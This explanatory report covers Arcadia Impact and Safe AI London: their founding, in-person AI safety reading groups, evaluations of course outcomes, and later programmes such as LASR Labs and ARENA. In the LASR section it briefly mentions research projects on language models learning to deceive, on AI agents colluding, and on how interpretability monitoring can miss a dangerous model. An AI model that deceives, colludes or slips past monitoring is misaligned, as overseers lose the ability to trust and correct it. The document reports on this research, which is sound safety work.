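# Arcadia Impact and Safe AI London: in-person AI safety courses, what followed them, and what is known of their results

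## What are Arcadia Impact and Safe AI London, and why were they set up?

Arcadia Impact is a London charity that helps students and professionals move into work on large global problems, above all the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. It began in 2022 as London EA Hub. Safe AI London (SAIL) is its project for people in the city who want to work on reducing those risks, and for a while it ran in-person reading groups. By 2025 SAIL had shrunk to little more than a website and a newsletter, and Arcadia was putting most of its effort into research and engineering programmes.

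AI safety means research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Much of the technical work concerns the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to reliably pursue what its designers intend. The policy work, known in the field as AI governance, deals with laws, institutions and the rules companies set for themselves. Field-building means recruiting, training and connecting people so that more of them work on a problem. Its results are hard to measure because it affects the problem indirectly, mostly through other people's careers.

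Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them. Its usual causes include global health, animal welfare and preventing catastrophes, such as those caused by AI. University groups do much of its recruiting. They introduce students to EA's ideas through discussion courses and encourage them to choose careers based on those ideas. Arcadia grew out of those groups. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA projects (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), paid for Arcadia's early work.

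### The founding

The fullest account of how Arcadia started comes from its co-director Joe Hardie, in a 2025 interview with Gergő Gaspar, who directs the European Network for AI Safety and writes a blog for other field-builders. They had a friendly conversation in Arcadia's office, which Gaspar also uses, and Hardie was recalling events from about three years before.

Hardie studied at the University of Sussex, in Brighton, and started an EA group there while, as he put it, quite new to the ideas. Through the movement he met a few people who wanted to do community building full time after graduating. He had not thought of it as a career, but Open Philanthropy was then offering funding for that kind of job. The team began informally, won its first funding, and became a formal organisation only some months later.

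Hardie told Gaspar that they were drawn to London by "a big gap" between the number of talented students there and the support on offer to them. Hardie meant that student groups lacked enough steady help, not that the whole city lacked support. The EA group at University College London (UCL) had already started the office that Arcadia went on to run. An older organisation with a confusingly similar name, EA London, was also active in the city. According to *EA London Update*, it had part-time paid organisers in 2017 and a full-time one from 2019. It became Effective Altruism UK in 2022.

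The first grant fits that picture. Good Ventures' public record of the award, *London Effective Altruism Hub*, is dated November 2022 and gives two purposes: supporting EA groups at four London universities, and running a coworking space for people with EA-related projects. Neither mentions AI safety. Hardie said only that SAIL started "a few years ago", so it is unclear whether the founders planned an AI safety project from the beginning or added one later. The wording of the grant suggests they added it later.

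### The launch post of January 2024

On 4 January 2024, Hardie announced on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that the organisation was now called Arcadia Impact, after more than a year as London EA Hub. He gave no reason for the change. The old acronym, LEAH, stayed on the office door.

The post covers three branches of work. The first was support for the EA groups at Imperial College London, UCL, King's College London (KCL) and the London School of Economics (LSE). Arcadia's staff mentored the student organisers, encouraged the groups to work together, and ran retreats and other events. The second was SAIL. The third was the LEAH Coworking Space, an office in central London for professionals and students with projects they hoped would do a lot of good. Arcadia also used the office for its own reading groups, socials and research sprints (short events at which small teams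 attempt a piece of research).

The post was also a job advertisement. Arcadia Impact was looking for a Head of Groups and a Head of AI Safety, with about two weeks to apply. The Head of AI Safety would run SAIL's reading groups, hackathons and machine-learning training, and design programmes for more advanced students. Arcadia was therefore still recruiting the person who would lead SAIL when it published this description of SAIL's work. Hardie reported that over 200 students had applied to the university groups' reading groups, and he gave careful visitor counts for the office. He gave no participant numbers for SAIL, so that part of the post is best read as a plan.

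### The case for London

Some of the argument for working in London is easy to check. According to Arcadia Impact, the four universities had over 114,000 students between them and all ranked in the world's top 50, with Imperial and UCL in the top 25 for computer science (Hardie did not name the ranking tables). Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had offices in the city or were opening them. Safety researchers were already there, at the start-up Conjecture, the non-profit Center on Long-Term Risk, and MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. The British government had just launched its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to do safety research within government.

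Other parts have much less support. Hardie called London the world's largest EA hub and Europe's largest hub for AI talent, without giving figures or sources. He wrote that AI safety groups at universities had shown "promising results" over the previous year, but named no group and no result. He also wrote that London's student groups had long been short of organisers compared with those at similar universities, which is the most important of these claims for explaining why Arcadia was set up. He did not count the organisers or name the other universities, but the claim may well be true, as people who worked with those groups every week were in a good position to know.

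The figure of 114,000 also overstates the number of students SAIL meant to reach. It counts every student in every subject, but SAIL planned to aim its outreach at technical courses in two of the four universities. Arcadia didn't estimate how many students that left, or how many of them would have found their way into AI safety without help. It assumed that interested, able students were being missed for lack of organisers. That was a reasonable assumption for a young charity to act on, but the post contains no evidence for it.

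A separate group, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, made a similar case at around the same time. They founded the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a research centre for people working on AI safety, and they called London the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area with offices from all the major AI labs. They added that many researchers and software engineers in London wanted to work on safety but could not or would not move to California, because of visas, partners or family. This makes their case better in one respect, because it explains why talent might go unused in London in particular, which a count of students does not. They also pointed to a government that had hosted the first AI safety summit, and to policy-makers and researchers who worked within half an hour of one another. They had no data on the unused talent either, and they too were writing to attract supporters.

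### The path SAIL had in mind

In the launch post, Arcadia Impact divided SAIL's work into five numbered activities. The post didn't require students to follow them in order, but they form a path from never having heard of AI safety to looking for a job in it.

A computer science student at Imperial might first hear of SAIL through outreach to her course. SAIL chose technical courses at Imperial and UCL because it expected to find the most relevant talent there, so a law student at KCL or an economics student at LSE would be less likely to hear of it this way.

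Next she joins a reading group or goes to a talk, and learns what the alignment problem is and why some people worry about it. SAIL had technical and governance versions of the reading group. Both drew on AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF), an introductory course of weekly readings and small-group discussion that the non-profit BlueDot Impact came to run.

If the arguments persuade her, she still needs technical skills, because understanding why a language model might behave badly doesn't teach her how to train one or study its internals. The third activity was therefore training in machine learning. SAIL would either run this itself or send people to ARENA, an intensive course in the engineering skills that safety research requires.

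She then tries some research, mainly to find out whether she is good at it and likes it. The post mentions research sprints, a mentored research programme called MARS London and, for those ready to go further, an introduction to MATS or a similar programme. A sprint takes only a weekend, so she loses little time if she hates it, and if she does well she has something to show when she next applies to a programme.

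The last activity, community building, ran alongside all the others. SAIL would use socials and retreats to bring together people in London interested in AI safety and connect them with openings in the field.

SAIL planned to run the early parts of this largely by itself and rely on other organisations for the later ones. ARENA and MATS chose their own participants, so SAIL could prepare students and encourage them to apply but could not offer them places. The plan therefore depended heavily on whether reading-group members were strong enough to get in elsewhere, and Arcadia did not say in the post how many had. It wrote only that students from its programmes in general had started full-time jobs, attended research programmes or continued studying, with a range of EA causes in mind.

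### SAIL and LISA

Safe AI London and the London Initiative for Safe AI have nearly the same name, both worked on AI safety in London, and started within a short time of each other. A commenter on the launch post asked which people to send to each organisation.

Arcadia Impact replied that the two had no official connection and had not worked together on any project. Arcadia aimed its events at students and young professionals who had not yet met the arguments for AI safety or the people who make them, while LISA was more for those already doing relevant research. Most people at the LEAH office worked alone or were the only person there from their organisation, and they worked on many causes. LISA housed whole organisations and training programmes. A few people had signed up to both.

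LISA's founders described themselves in much the same way. LISA opened in September 2023, and its tenants included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and BlueDot Impact, whose course SAIL was teaching. Fox and colleagues planned to admit as residents mostly people with a record of good safety research or a convincing reference. They thought the worst shortage came late in a career path, when researchers had finished a programme such as MATS and could not find a post. SAIL worked with people who had not yet started on that path.

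The separation has since become less clear. Fox and colleagues already listed LASR Labs, Arcadia's full-time research programme, among the groups that came to LISA, and in 2025 Hardie told Gaspar that it was one of the programmes that filled LISA's desks. The difference in audience was always between SAIL and LISA. As Arcadia moved towards people with more experience, it needed the sort of space LISA had.

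### The people, and the changes since 2025

At the time of the interview, Arcadia had seven full-time staff. None of them had SAIL as their main job, going by the roles Hardie described to Gaspar. Hardie and Erin Robertson were co-directors. Hardie worked mostly on operations and Robertson mostly on LASR Labs, where Brandon also worked. Justin worked mostly on the AI Safety Engineering Taskforce, in which experienced engineers work on safety projects. Belle worked on the Orion AI Governance Initiative, which is for students of policy, and Ben worked on the AI Governance Taskforce. Alicia Pollard supported the student groups and ran a part-time research programme for students.

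Arcadia became a registered charity on 27 February 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Arcadia Impact* entry. Its later notices call it a registered charity founded in 2022, which is accurate but could be misread as meaning that it registered that year. The entry lists four trustees. The charity's first formal purpose is to educate the public about catastrophic and global risks, especially those from AI. Its other purposes include providing cheap coworking space for other charities.

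At the end of 2025, Arcadia moved its student and community work to a new brand, Impact First, led by Pollard, and kept the AI safety programmes. Impact First explained the split in *Community and Operations Manager/Associate* (2025), a job notice from late December, saying that AI safety had increasingly come to define Arcadia's mission. Impact First also took over the office, so the name LEAH is no longer used. Pollard introduced Impact First on the EA Forum as a new organisation supported by Arcadia, but the job notice describes it as a project under Arcadia.

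So the university work Arcadia started with is now run by a team that was hoping to grow from one person to two. *Operations Associate* (2026), a March notice from Arcadia Impact, lists LASR Labs and the AI Governance Taskforce as the organisation's core training programmes, and Orion, Impact First and the engineering taskforce as projects it sponsors. The notice lists SAIL in neither group.

Arcadia has also begun to employ its own researchers. In *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*, Draganov and Robertson (2026) described a new alignment team of eight, funded by a grant from the AI Security Institute, with which it works closely. The team was recruiting for two more posts, both at LISA's office. Robertson disclosed in the article that she was working part time at Coefficient Giving, Arcadia's main funder, and would go full time there at the end of June 2026.

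## How did the in-person courses work, and what is known about their results?

SAIL's reading groups used an existing course, AI Safety Fundamentals, which people in Cambridge had put together because their local discussion group wasn't working.

### The course

In 2020 that discussion group was the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge. Its members met to discuss a paper or blog post they had read. EA Cambridge, the city's effective altruism group, described the problems with these meetings in its retrospective on the 2021 course. It was unclear whether newcomers needed to know machine learning. Regulars had large gaps in their knowledge, keen new members stopped coming, and people who already knew the subject got little out of the meetings. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, offered to choose readings and put them in a sensible order.

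The first round, in early 2021, had ten participants, all leaders of local AI safety groups. Ngo and another researcher, Evan Hubinger, each led five of them for seven weeks. EA Cambridge wanted the ten participants to lead later rounds. For the second round, that summer, it expected about 50 applications and got more than 250, perhaps because many people were stuck at home in lockdown. It accepted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators, and they all met on Zoom.

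Each week, participants read for about two hours, then spent an hour and a half discussing the readings with a facilitator and a few others. The facilitator knew the field, kept the conversation going and helped with questions, but did not lecture. EA Cambridge grouped people by their knowledge of AI safety and machine learning and by career stage, to avoid the mix that had spoiled the old discussion group. After seven weeks, participants could choose to spend about ten hours over the next month on a project. They liked having a deadline, though many wanted more time, more help or someone to work with. The written exercises mostly failed because facilitators never asked about them.

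By 2023 the course had taken the form that most local groups copied. BlueDot Impact, which the Cambridge organisers had set up to run it, advertised eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week project. The advertised workload was about four hours a week, so that people could fit the course around a job or a degree. The alignment course was mainly for people who might go into technical research, and BlueDot ran a separate course on governance.

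MIT AI Alignment's current reading list, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), gives an idea of what the courses cover. It opens with a self-paced introduction to machine learning, then turns to what drives progress in AI and how fast it is going. The next topics are outer alignment, the problem that designers may reward a system for something slightly different from what they want, and inner alignment, the problem that even with the right reward, the system may learn some other goal. The list also covers technical approaches to safety and the state of AI policy. MIT's group kept the eight weeks but set no work outside the weekly meetings. BlueDot now offers the project phase separately as the *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, a free 25-hour online course with weekly check-ins.

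### The London reading groups

Before the third round, in early 2022, EA Cambridge offered to share its materials and how-to guides with any local group that wanted to run the course, and to advise organisers one-to-one. It also planned to help arrange in-person cohorts within the global programme. A local group still needed a room, participants and someone who knew enough to lead the discussion. EA Cambridge expected good facilitators to be the hardest to find, and was offering its own facilitators £800 each.

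SAIL ran technical and governance reading groups in London, but there is very little information about what happened in the sessions. In *AI Safety Fundamentals*, Walker published online notes from a reading group at Imperial College London that worked through the course and discussed the readings each week. This sounds like one of SAIL's groups, but Walker doesn't mention SAIL, and a student society could have run it.

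Neither SAIL nor Arcadia appears to have published how many people enrolled in the courses, how many finished or what they did next. Arcadia Impact's launch post mentions 200 or more applicants, but they had applied to the university EA groups, not to SAIL.

The event page for another Safe AI London event, a *Hackathon* held with Apart Research, records nine attendees. It invited people to spend a weekend at LISA's office building an AI safety start-up, with free dinners and up to $1,000 in prizes. Attendance at the reading groups can't be inferred from this figure, since they required much less of people in any one week.

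SAIL is also listed under a later course. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, keeps a list of courses that have used its free textbook, the AI Safety Atlas. That list, *AI Safety Courses*, includes SAIL among the groups that completed an eight-week programme with an optional four-week project, as part of AI Safety Collab. In this joint scheme, many local groups recruit for one introductory course. CeSIA gives no date, but the entry is close to one for a Collab round with 236 participants, which AIS Collab Germany, the scheme's German branch, dates to spring 2025. Thirty-two of those participants were from London, more than from any other city. Some or all of them may have come through SAIL, but AIS Collab Germany doesn't name the group that recruited them.

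### Why the courses faded

By 2025 SAIL had shrunk to a website and a newsletter. Hardie told Gaspar that year that Arcadia had done less with it over the previous year or so than he would have liked, because the staff were busy with other projects. He did not say that the reading groups had gone badly or that nobody came. He said people were still finding the website and asking how to get involved, and he wanted to support student AI safety societies and small events.

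The shortage of staff time is easy to believe. One of the hackathon's three hosts was Justin Olive, presumably the Justin who by 2025 worked mostly on the engineering taskforce. The Collab course is also consistent with a shortage, because a project with hardly any staff could run it. ENAIS, the network that Gaspar directs, supplied the curriculum, facilitator training and marketing templates. The local group mainly had to publicise the course, find facilitators if it could, and talk to the keenest participants afterwards.

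SAIL seems to have become even less active since. A copy of Arcadia Impact's home page from February 2026 lists five projects, none of them SAIL. When Impact First launched, it did not mention SAIL either. No closure seems to have been announced, so SAIL may still exist in some form, but there is no sign of a SAIL course in 2026.

Over the same period, Arcadia began working more with experienced professionals. Hardie explained that AI safety had been a niche subject a few years earlier, with little media attention. Then ChatGPT and similar systems made AI much more visible and obviously capable, and people well into their careers began asking how they could help. He insisted that Arcadia still worked with students. Gaspar also attributed the change to the field's shortage of people with the experience to manage others, which an eight-week introduction can do little to fix.

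Hardie also thought that many students would rather do research than read about it. He said Arcadia's part-time research groups for students had been "really popular" and seemed a good way to reach people who wanted to have an impact through research. Gaspar agreed that it is easier to interest students in a project with a clear output than in a lot of philosophy. Both were describing what attracts students, and Hardie had no figures on whether research groups or reading groups lead more people into the field. He said community builders were still working out how the two compare.

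He did say, in the reading groups' favour, that many applicants to LASR Labs, Arcadia's full-time research programme, have already done something like the AISF course. The course is at least a common step towards more advanced programmes. He didn't say how many applicants had taken it with SAIL, and people keen enough to apply to LASR might have found the readings by themselves.

### How BlueDot counted careers

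Evaluators of training programmes use the term "counterfactual effect" for the difference between what a course's participants went on to do and what they would have done without it. If a student takes a course and later gets a safety job, the course deserves full credit only if she would not have got the job without it. If she would have got it a year later anyway, the course deserves credit only for the extra year she spends in the job.

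BlueDot has made the most serious attempt to estimate this for an AISF course, using the online alignment course that its team ran in 2022. The team received 450 applications and accepted 342 people, at a cost of £440 each. From the application forms and CVs, it judged that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. Two years later it looked up each of them on LinkedIn and elsewhere, and sent out a survey in January 2024. It concluded that 123 were now working on AI safety more or less full time. (BlueDot gave this as 37% of the group, but it comes to 36%.)

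That is 105 more people than at the start. BlueDot checked what each had written about their career plans when they applied, and 85 had already said that they wanted to work on AI safety. BlueDot believed that the course had helped these people find good roles sooner and do better in them, but not that it had changed their direction. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans. After comparing those plans with what they had done since and reading their survey replies, BlueDot attributed their move into the field to the course.

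The course cost about £150,000 (£440 for each of 342 people), or about £7,500 for each of the estimated 20 people who would not otherwise have been working on AI safety. If the estimate is anywhere near right, this is very cheap, since £7,500 would pay a researcher in London for only a couple of months.

The estimate may well be wrong. BlueDot first wrote that "most of the 20" would not be in the field without the course, and then counted all 20 in its conclusion. If the true number were 15, the cost would be about £10,000 each. ChatGPT also came out during the period, January 2022 to January 2024, and it drew in many people who had never taken a course, as Hardie pointed out. Someone who applied for an AI alignment course, even with no career in mind, would surely have been more likely than most to be drawn in this way.

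BlueDot gave no figure for the 108 applicants the team turned down, though it could have looked them up in the same way. They would have been a useful but imperfect comparison group, since the team presumably preferred stronger candidates. If a quarter of them had ended up in AI safety anyway, the 36% would look much less impressive.

The calculation is also unfair to the course because it leaves out any benefit to the other 85 people. If the course got each of them into the field six months early, that would add more than 40 years of work, possibly worth more than the 20 converts. BlueDot didn't estimate how much time the course saved them.

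None of this can be applied to SAIL. BlueDot's participants came from an international pool of applicants, and at least 85 of them already wanted the career. SAIL was looking for students who had not yet heard the arguments, many of whom would still have been at university two years later. SAIL's cost per person and number of participants are also unknown. Even BlueDot's own later courses are different, because it has rebuilt the teaching and now tracks attendance, which it mostly failed to do in 2022. According to more recent publicity for BlueDot, on the event page *Q&A with Dewi Erwan on AI Safety Entrepreneurship and Founding BlueDot Impact*, it has trained over 5,000 people, and around 1,000 graduates are in "high-impact jobs". Those totals include biosecurity as well as AI, and the page gives no estimate of how many graduates would have had such jobs anyway.

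### Results from other local groups

AI Safety Collab looks like a better guide to SAIL because it works through local groups and SAIL took part in it. In early 2025 it advertised a 63% completion rate and an average satisfaction rating of 8.9 out of 10. ENAIS used the same figures that summer.

The advertisements don't explain where the figures come from. The closest thing to a source is the unfinished public report by AIS Collab Germany on its first two rounds:

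| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 118 | 83 |
| Came to at least one session | 63 | 60 |
| Completed the course | 30 | 38 |
| Online groups | about 10 | 8 |
| In-person groups | 2–4 | 1 |
| Survey replies | about 18 | about 8 |
| Would recommend it (out of 10) | 7.8 | 7 |
| Community feeling (out of 10) | 8.9 | 9.1 |

The 63% completion rate matches summer 2024, when 38 of the 60 people who came finished. The organisers had accepted 82 people, so fewer than half of those accepted finished. The winter rate was 48%, even excluding people who never came.

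The advertised satisfaction score of 8.9 is odder, because the German report gives that number only once, as the winter score for community feeling. The report's closest measure of satisfaction is whether people would recommend the course, which scored 7.8 in winter and 7 in summer. The Collab also ran groups outside Germany and may have had other data. But if the advertised figures come from this report, somebody took the completion rate from one round and the community score from another, and relabelled the score as satisfaction.

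The surveys were small. AIS Collab Germany reported that about a quarter of its summer participants would not have taken part in anything on AI safety without the course, but with about eight replies, that is two people. The winter figure was half, or about nine people. The organisers called their results indicative. People who dropped out are also the least likely to fill in a form at the end, so the scores mostly reflect the views of those who liked the course enough to stay.

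Later figures may show the same thing, since fewer people were finishing and the average score had gone up. In December 2025, ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* reported a 54% completion rate for recent cohorts and a satisfaction score of 9.5. ENAIS was also cutting the course to an orientation week and four weeks of discussion. By late 2026, the Collab's page advertised the *Better Futures Fellowship*, a remote programme on a different subject, and cited over 1,000 participants and an average recommendation of 8.97 across 11 rounds of AI safety courses.

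Whether participants change their plans matters more than whether they were satisfied, but their answers depend partly on how organisers ask. At the end of its 2021 course, EA Cambridge asked participants how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety, and how likely they had been before the course began. The average rise was 10% among the 83 of 168 participants who replied. EA Cambridge waited until the end to ask both questions because applicants might exaggerate their interest to get a place. That is a fair worry, but people are not good at remembering what they used to think, especially after seven weeks with someone who hopes they will be persuaded.

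*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes a course that asked participants about their career plans in the first session and again in the seventh. There were 22 replies the first time and 16 the second, and the answers had hardly changed. The facilitator who wrote it up had not noticed people changing their plans either, and was surprised because they had started out convinced that the problem was extremely urgent. This was one small group, but asking at both the start and the end is the better method, and it gave the more discouraging result.

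### Did meeting in person help?

EA Cambridge made a good case for studying in a group rather than alone, but its argument doesn't show that the group should meet in person. People do the reading because others expect them to, a facilitator can clear up confusion, and participants make friends who pass on news of jobs and funding. Several participants who had met on Zoom said it helped to meet others who took the subject seriously and did not treat it as science fiction.

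Meeting in the same city might also help. It is harder to quit a course when you see the same five people every week, and a London student could also attend events at the LEAH office or meet researchers who worked nearby. Hardie told Gaspar that Arcadia's staff often met students directly and helped them apply to its programmes. That would be hard to do for hundreds of online participants around the world, and it may have been the best reason to run a course in person.

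No one seems to have measured the difference between in-person and online groups. The German rounds included a few in-person groups, but AIS Collab Germany did not report their results separately. Completion was higher in the summer, when only one group met in person, and community feeling scored about 9 in both rounds even though most groups were online. There were too few replies to prove much, but these results don't support the idea that online groups feel impersonal. An organiser could test the difference properly without much difficulty by taking Londoners who were willing to do either version, randomly assigning them to meet in person or online, and following up with them two years later.

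## What replaced the courses, and what did the newer programmes produce?

Participants in SAIL's reading groups read and talked, while those in Arcadia's newer programmes mostly make something, usually a research paper or a piece of software. That makes the results easier to inspect. Most of what Arcadia has published about these programmes concerns the papers and software, with much less about what happened to the participants.

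### From AI Safety Hub Labs to LASR Labs

LASR Labs began under a different organisation, AI Safety Hub, which ran it as AI Safety Hub Labs in the summer of 2023. Five teams of early-career researchers each spent 12 weeks on a project, part time or full time, supervised by a more senior researcher. AI Safety Hub couldn't afford to pay the participants.

Each team tried to write a paper in the style of a machine-learning conference. One studied how language models learn to deceive, and another how AI agents might collude. A third studied a method for using a model's internal activity to detect whether a statement is true. A fourth compared mathematical ways of specifying a goal, and the fifth tested which features of a text a model comes to rely on during further training. AI Safety Hub had mainly wanted to get people started in research, and wrote that it was pleasantly surprised by the quality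 of the work. The projects were small. The team that studied further training, for example, used no model larger than GPT-2 Large, which was then four years old.

By April 2024, when LASR Labs (2024) advertised the next round, the programme had its present name and was due to run full time from LISA's office. Participants would get travel expenses and free weekday lunches and dinners, but still no wage. LASR Labs introduced a stipend with the following round, in February 2025, offering £11,000 for 13 weeks. For the round that starts in January 2027, it has raised the stipend to £15,000, the equivalent of £60,000 a year, up from £44,000. The increase probably makes a large difference to who applies, because an engineer with rent to pay would find it harder to work without a wage than a student with a free summer.

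### How a LASR round works

Participants spend the first week studying possible projects (about 12 in 2024) and trying to work out which matter most. LASR considers choosing a question a research skill, because two teams can do equally good work on questions of very different importance. It admits that this judgement often takes many years to develop. At the end of the week, participants state their preferences and LASR sorts them into teams of three or four.

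Each team then has 12 weeks to write and submit a paper. The supervisors are experienced researchers, often from Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute or a university. LASR's own staff manage the projects and provide workshops, talks and career coaching. Teams choose from projects that are already roughly defined, so they don't have to spend the first month looking for a research question, but they presumably get less practice at coming up with one.

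Participants in the 2024 round of LASR gave an average of 9.25 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend it. LASR didn't publish how many people replied.

### The papers

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, the best known of which are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. These conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings with their own reviewers, who are usually more lenient and often accept short papers and unfinished work. A workshop paper at NeurIPS is therefore a much smaller achievement than a main-conference paper, although "accepted to NeurIPS" could describe either.

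| Round | Papers accepted | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, as AI Safety Hub Labs | Four of five teams | NeurIPS workshops or the ICLR conference |
| Summer 2024 | All five | NeurIPS workshops |
| Spring 2025 | Half | NeurIPS (LASR doesn't say whether workshops or main conference) |

AI Safety Hub had counted three workshop papers from the 2023 programme and two more under review. A fourth paper was accepted after the programme ended, presumably the one at ICLR.

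The most successful paper to come out of the summer of 2024 was *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024). It examined sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a language model's internal activity into features that people can understand, such as one that responds to mathematics. The team found that a seemingly reliable feature can fail to respond in some cases where it should, because a more specific feature responds instead. Watching a model's features may therefore fail to reveal that it is dangerous.

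ML Anthology's page on David Chanin lists that project as a NeurIPS workshop paper in 2024 and a main conference paper in 2025. Chanin and colleagues presented the later version as a talk on 4 December 2025, a format given to only a small share of accepted papers.

LASR Labs had listed the project behind this talk among its 2024 outputs, but its notice for the summer 2026 round mentions the talk in the same sentence as the spring 2025 cohort's papers, so a reader could easily misattribute it to that cohort. The spring 2025 cohort's own result is less clear. In its latest notice, LASR counts three main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025, including the one that earned the talk, which leaves at most two for the spring cohort. Either that cohort wrote no more than four papers, or the half that were accepted included workshop papers.

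Even on the cautious reading, this is a good record for three-month projects, since some participants had never worked on AI safety before. Hardie told Gaspar that other safety papers had cited some of the 2024 work, though he didn't say how many. Citations are a better sign of usefulness than acceptance alone. It is harder to know how much of the research would have happened anyway, because the supervisors knew the field and some might have published similar papers with other collaborators.

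### Do 90% of LASR's alumni work in AI safety?

In 2026 LASR began advertising that 90% of alumni from previous cohorts had gone on to work in AI safety or security, and named the AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, OpenAI and Coefficient Giving among their employers. It used the 90% figure in its notices for the summer 2026 and winter 2027 rounds, but neither notice gives the number of alumni, the date when LASR checked on them, or a definition of AI safety work.

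The 90% figure could change a lot depending on which kinds of work it counts. In April 2024, LASR reported that three people from the 2023 round were working at the AI Safety Institute and one at OpenAI. Several others were still collaborating with their supervisors or doing safety research in a PhD. AI Safety Hub had named 22 participants, so those four jobs accounted for 18% of them. The share would be much higher if it included the PhD students and collaborators. More of the 22 may well have found jobs since then, but nobody outside LASR can tell which kinds of work make up the 90%. Coefficient Giving is a funder, so an alumnus there probably assesses grants. That may be valuable to the field, but most people wouldn't picture it when reading about a research programme.

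It also matters whether LASR traced everyone or counted only those who answered a survey. Results from MATS, the mentoring programme to which SAIL hoped to send its best students, show how much difference this can make. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78% of respondents were working on alignment or doing independent research on it. The 72 respondents made up 46% of alumni from the first four rounds. If none of the others worked on alignment, the share among all these alumni would be about 36%, and if all of them did, it would be about 90%. LASR's groups are small enough that it could have traced everyone, but it hasn't said whether it did.

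Even if it did, and 90% is right, LASR chose people who were already likely to end up in AI safety. In a 2025 interview, Hardie said that about 500 people had applied for a round that had recently closed. Applicants sent a CV and written answers, then took a coding test and had an interview. Most of those who got in already understood AI safety fairly well and cared about it. LASR also aims its advertising at people who want to join a technical safety team within a year. Someone who wants such a job and can beat hundreds of others to a place has decent prospects with or without LASR. As with BlueDot's course, the useful comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed out.

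LASR clearly made a difference to some people. Andrew Draganov was taking part in the programme when Arcadia brought him in to help it apply for money from the AI Security Institute, according to *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*. The application succeeded, and he became research lead of the new alignment team. He is unlikely to have got that job without LASR. He has also supervised a LASR project, as has Felix Hofstätter of Apollo Research, who was on the 2023 team that studied deception. We can't estimate from two examples what percentage of participants benefited.

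### What ARENA reports about its course

ARENA, the engineering course that SAIL also recommended to its students, takes place in the same office as LASR and attracts a similar number of applicants. Its organisers publish a long report after each round, which includes much of the detail missing from LASR's notices.

ARENA received 571 applications for its May and June 2026 round. Twenty-seven people started and 26 finished. All 26 completed surveys before the course and on its last day. On average, they rated their skill at reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it) at 3 out of 10 before the course and 6 afterwards. They guessed that learning all the material alone would have taken them nearly ten weeks instead of the course's five. The complaints ARENA published included rushed lectures, a crowded office and bedrooms without air conditioning in a heatwave. Average enjoyment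 was 8.8 out of 10, down from the 9.7 ARENA reported for its January round.

The career figures are the most useful part. At the end of the course, the 26 participants were in these positions:

| Position at the end of the course | People |
|---|---|
| Had a full-time AI safety job starting within four months | 6 |
| Were in a hiring process for one | 6 |
| Were applying | 8 |
| Planned to apply later | 5 |
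| Did not plan to work in AI safety | 1 |

ARENA could have boasted that 96% of its graduates had, or wanted, a job in AI safety. It disclosed instead that all six people with jobs had received their offers before the course began. Only two of the hiring processes had come about because of the course. (ARENA did get a little carried away with those two, and called them "counterfactual placements" when neither person had yet got the job.)

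The reports rely on participants' ratings of their own skills, and the surveys ended too early to show who was eventually hired. ARENA also gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another. LASR's 90% figure may rest on a longer follow-up, which would make it better evidence in that respect. But readers can find the problems in ARENA's numbers by reading its report, and they can't check LASR's figure in the same way.

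### Programmes for students

Impact Research Groups came closest to replacing what SAIL had offered students. Participants worked on a research question in small groups with a mentor, for a few hours a week over eight weeks, and then presented their work to a panel of judges. Most were undergraduates in London who were new to AI safety. About 40 people took part in the last round before Hardie's interview. He said that getting in was not very hard for anyone who put effort into the application. LASR is certainly harder to get into.

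Only two of the five subject areas were about AI, one technical and one on governance. The others were animal welfare, global health and biosecurity. One group studied how AI companies use people's data, and another looked at alternative proteins in China and South-East Asia.

Hardie said that most participants carried on with their degrees. Some graduates had found jobs in the area they had researched, while other participants had helped to run university groups or joined another Arcadia programme. He gave no numbers. The programme may have more room than LASR to change participants' plans, because they arrive knowing less, but it would take years to find out.

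The Orion AI Governance Initiative is for students who know about policy and need to learn about the technology. In 2025 it ran a one-week, full-time, in-person course that covered how AI works, including some of the mathematics, as well as hardware, supply chains and approaches to governance. Most students went on to a two-week project. Orion paired some of them with mentors who worked in AI governance, and it was about to place two interns with think tanks as a pilot. Hardie said the mentoring was too new to have produced much. Arcadia Impact was still advertising the course, mentoring and internships in early 2026, but doesn't seem to have published any results.

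### Programmes for experienced professionals

The AI Governance Taskforce serves mid-career and senior professionals who want to move into AI governance. For the summer 2026 round, Arcadia Impact (2026) asked participants to work remotely and unpaid for eight hours a week over 12 weeks. A lawyer or civil servant could try out the field this way without leaving their job. Small teams would each work with an outside expert on one of six questions. One team would study the testing of AI agents in military command, and another would study whether a weak international treaty on AI is better than none.

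The announcement doesn't say what became of earlier participants, but some of their research is public. Good Ancestors' *AI Governance Summer Fellowship* presents two projects from a 2024–25 partnership with the Taskforce. One is a paper arguing that Pacific Island nations could vote together to influence global rules on AI. The idea is specific and fairly unusual, but it is not yet clear whether any government has taken it up.

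The AI Safety Engineering Taskforce (ASET) has produced work that other organisations use. It recruits experienced software engineers, many of whom have never worked on AI safety. Most of its first group came through people Arcadia's staff already knew. The group worked with Inspect, the AI Security Institute's free software for running evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do and how it behaves.

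ASET's main product is Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests that run on Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire named Arcadia and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, as UK AISI's partners in the project. People confuse the collection with the software, so Jay, the collection's head of technology and standards, has explained online that a different team runs Inspect. This affects how much credit Arcadia deserves. For example, UK AISI reports that Apollo Research gave up its own evaluation software for Inspect, but that doesn't show that ASET's collection succeeded.

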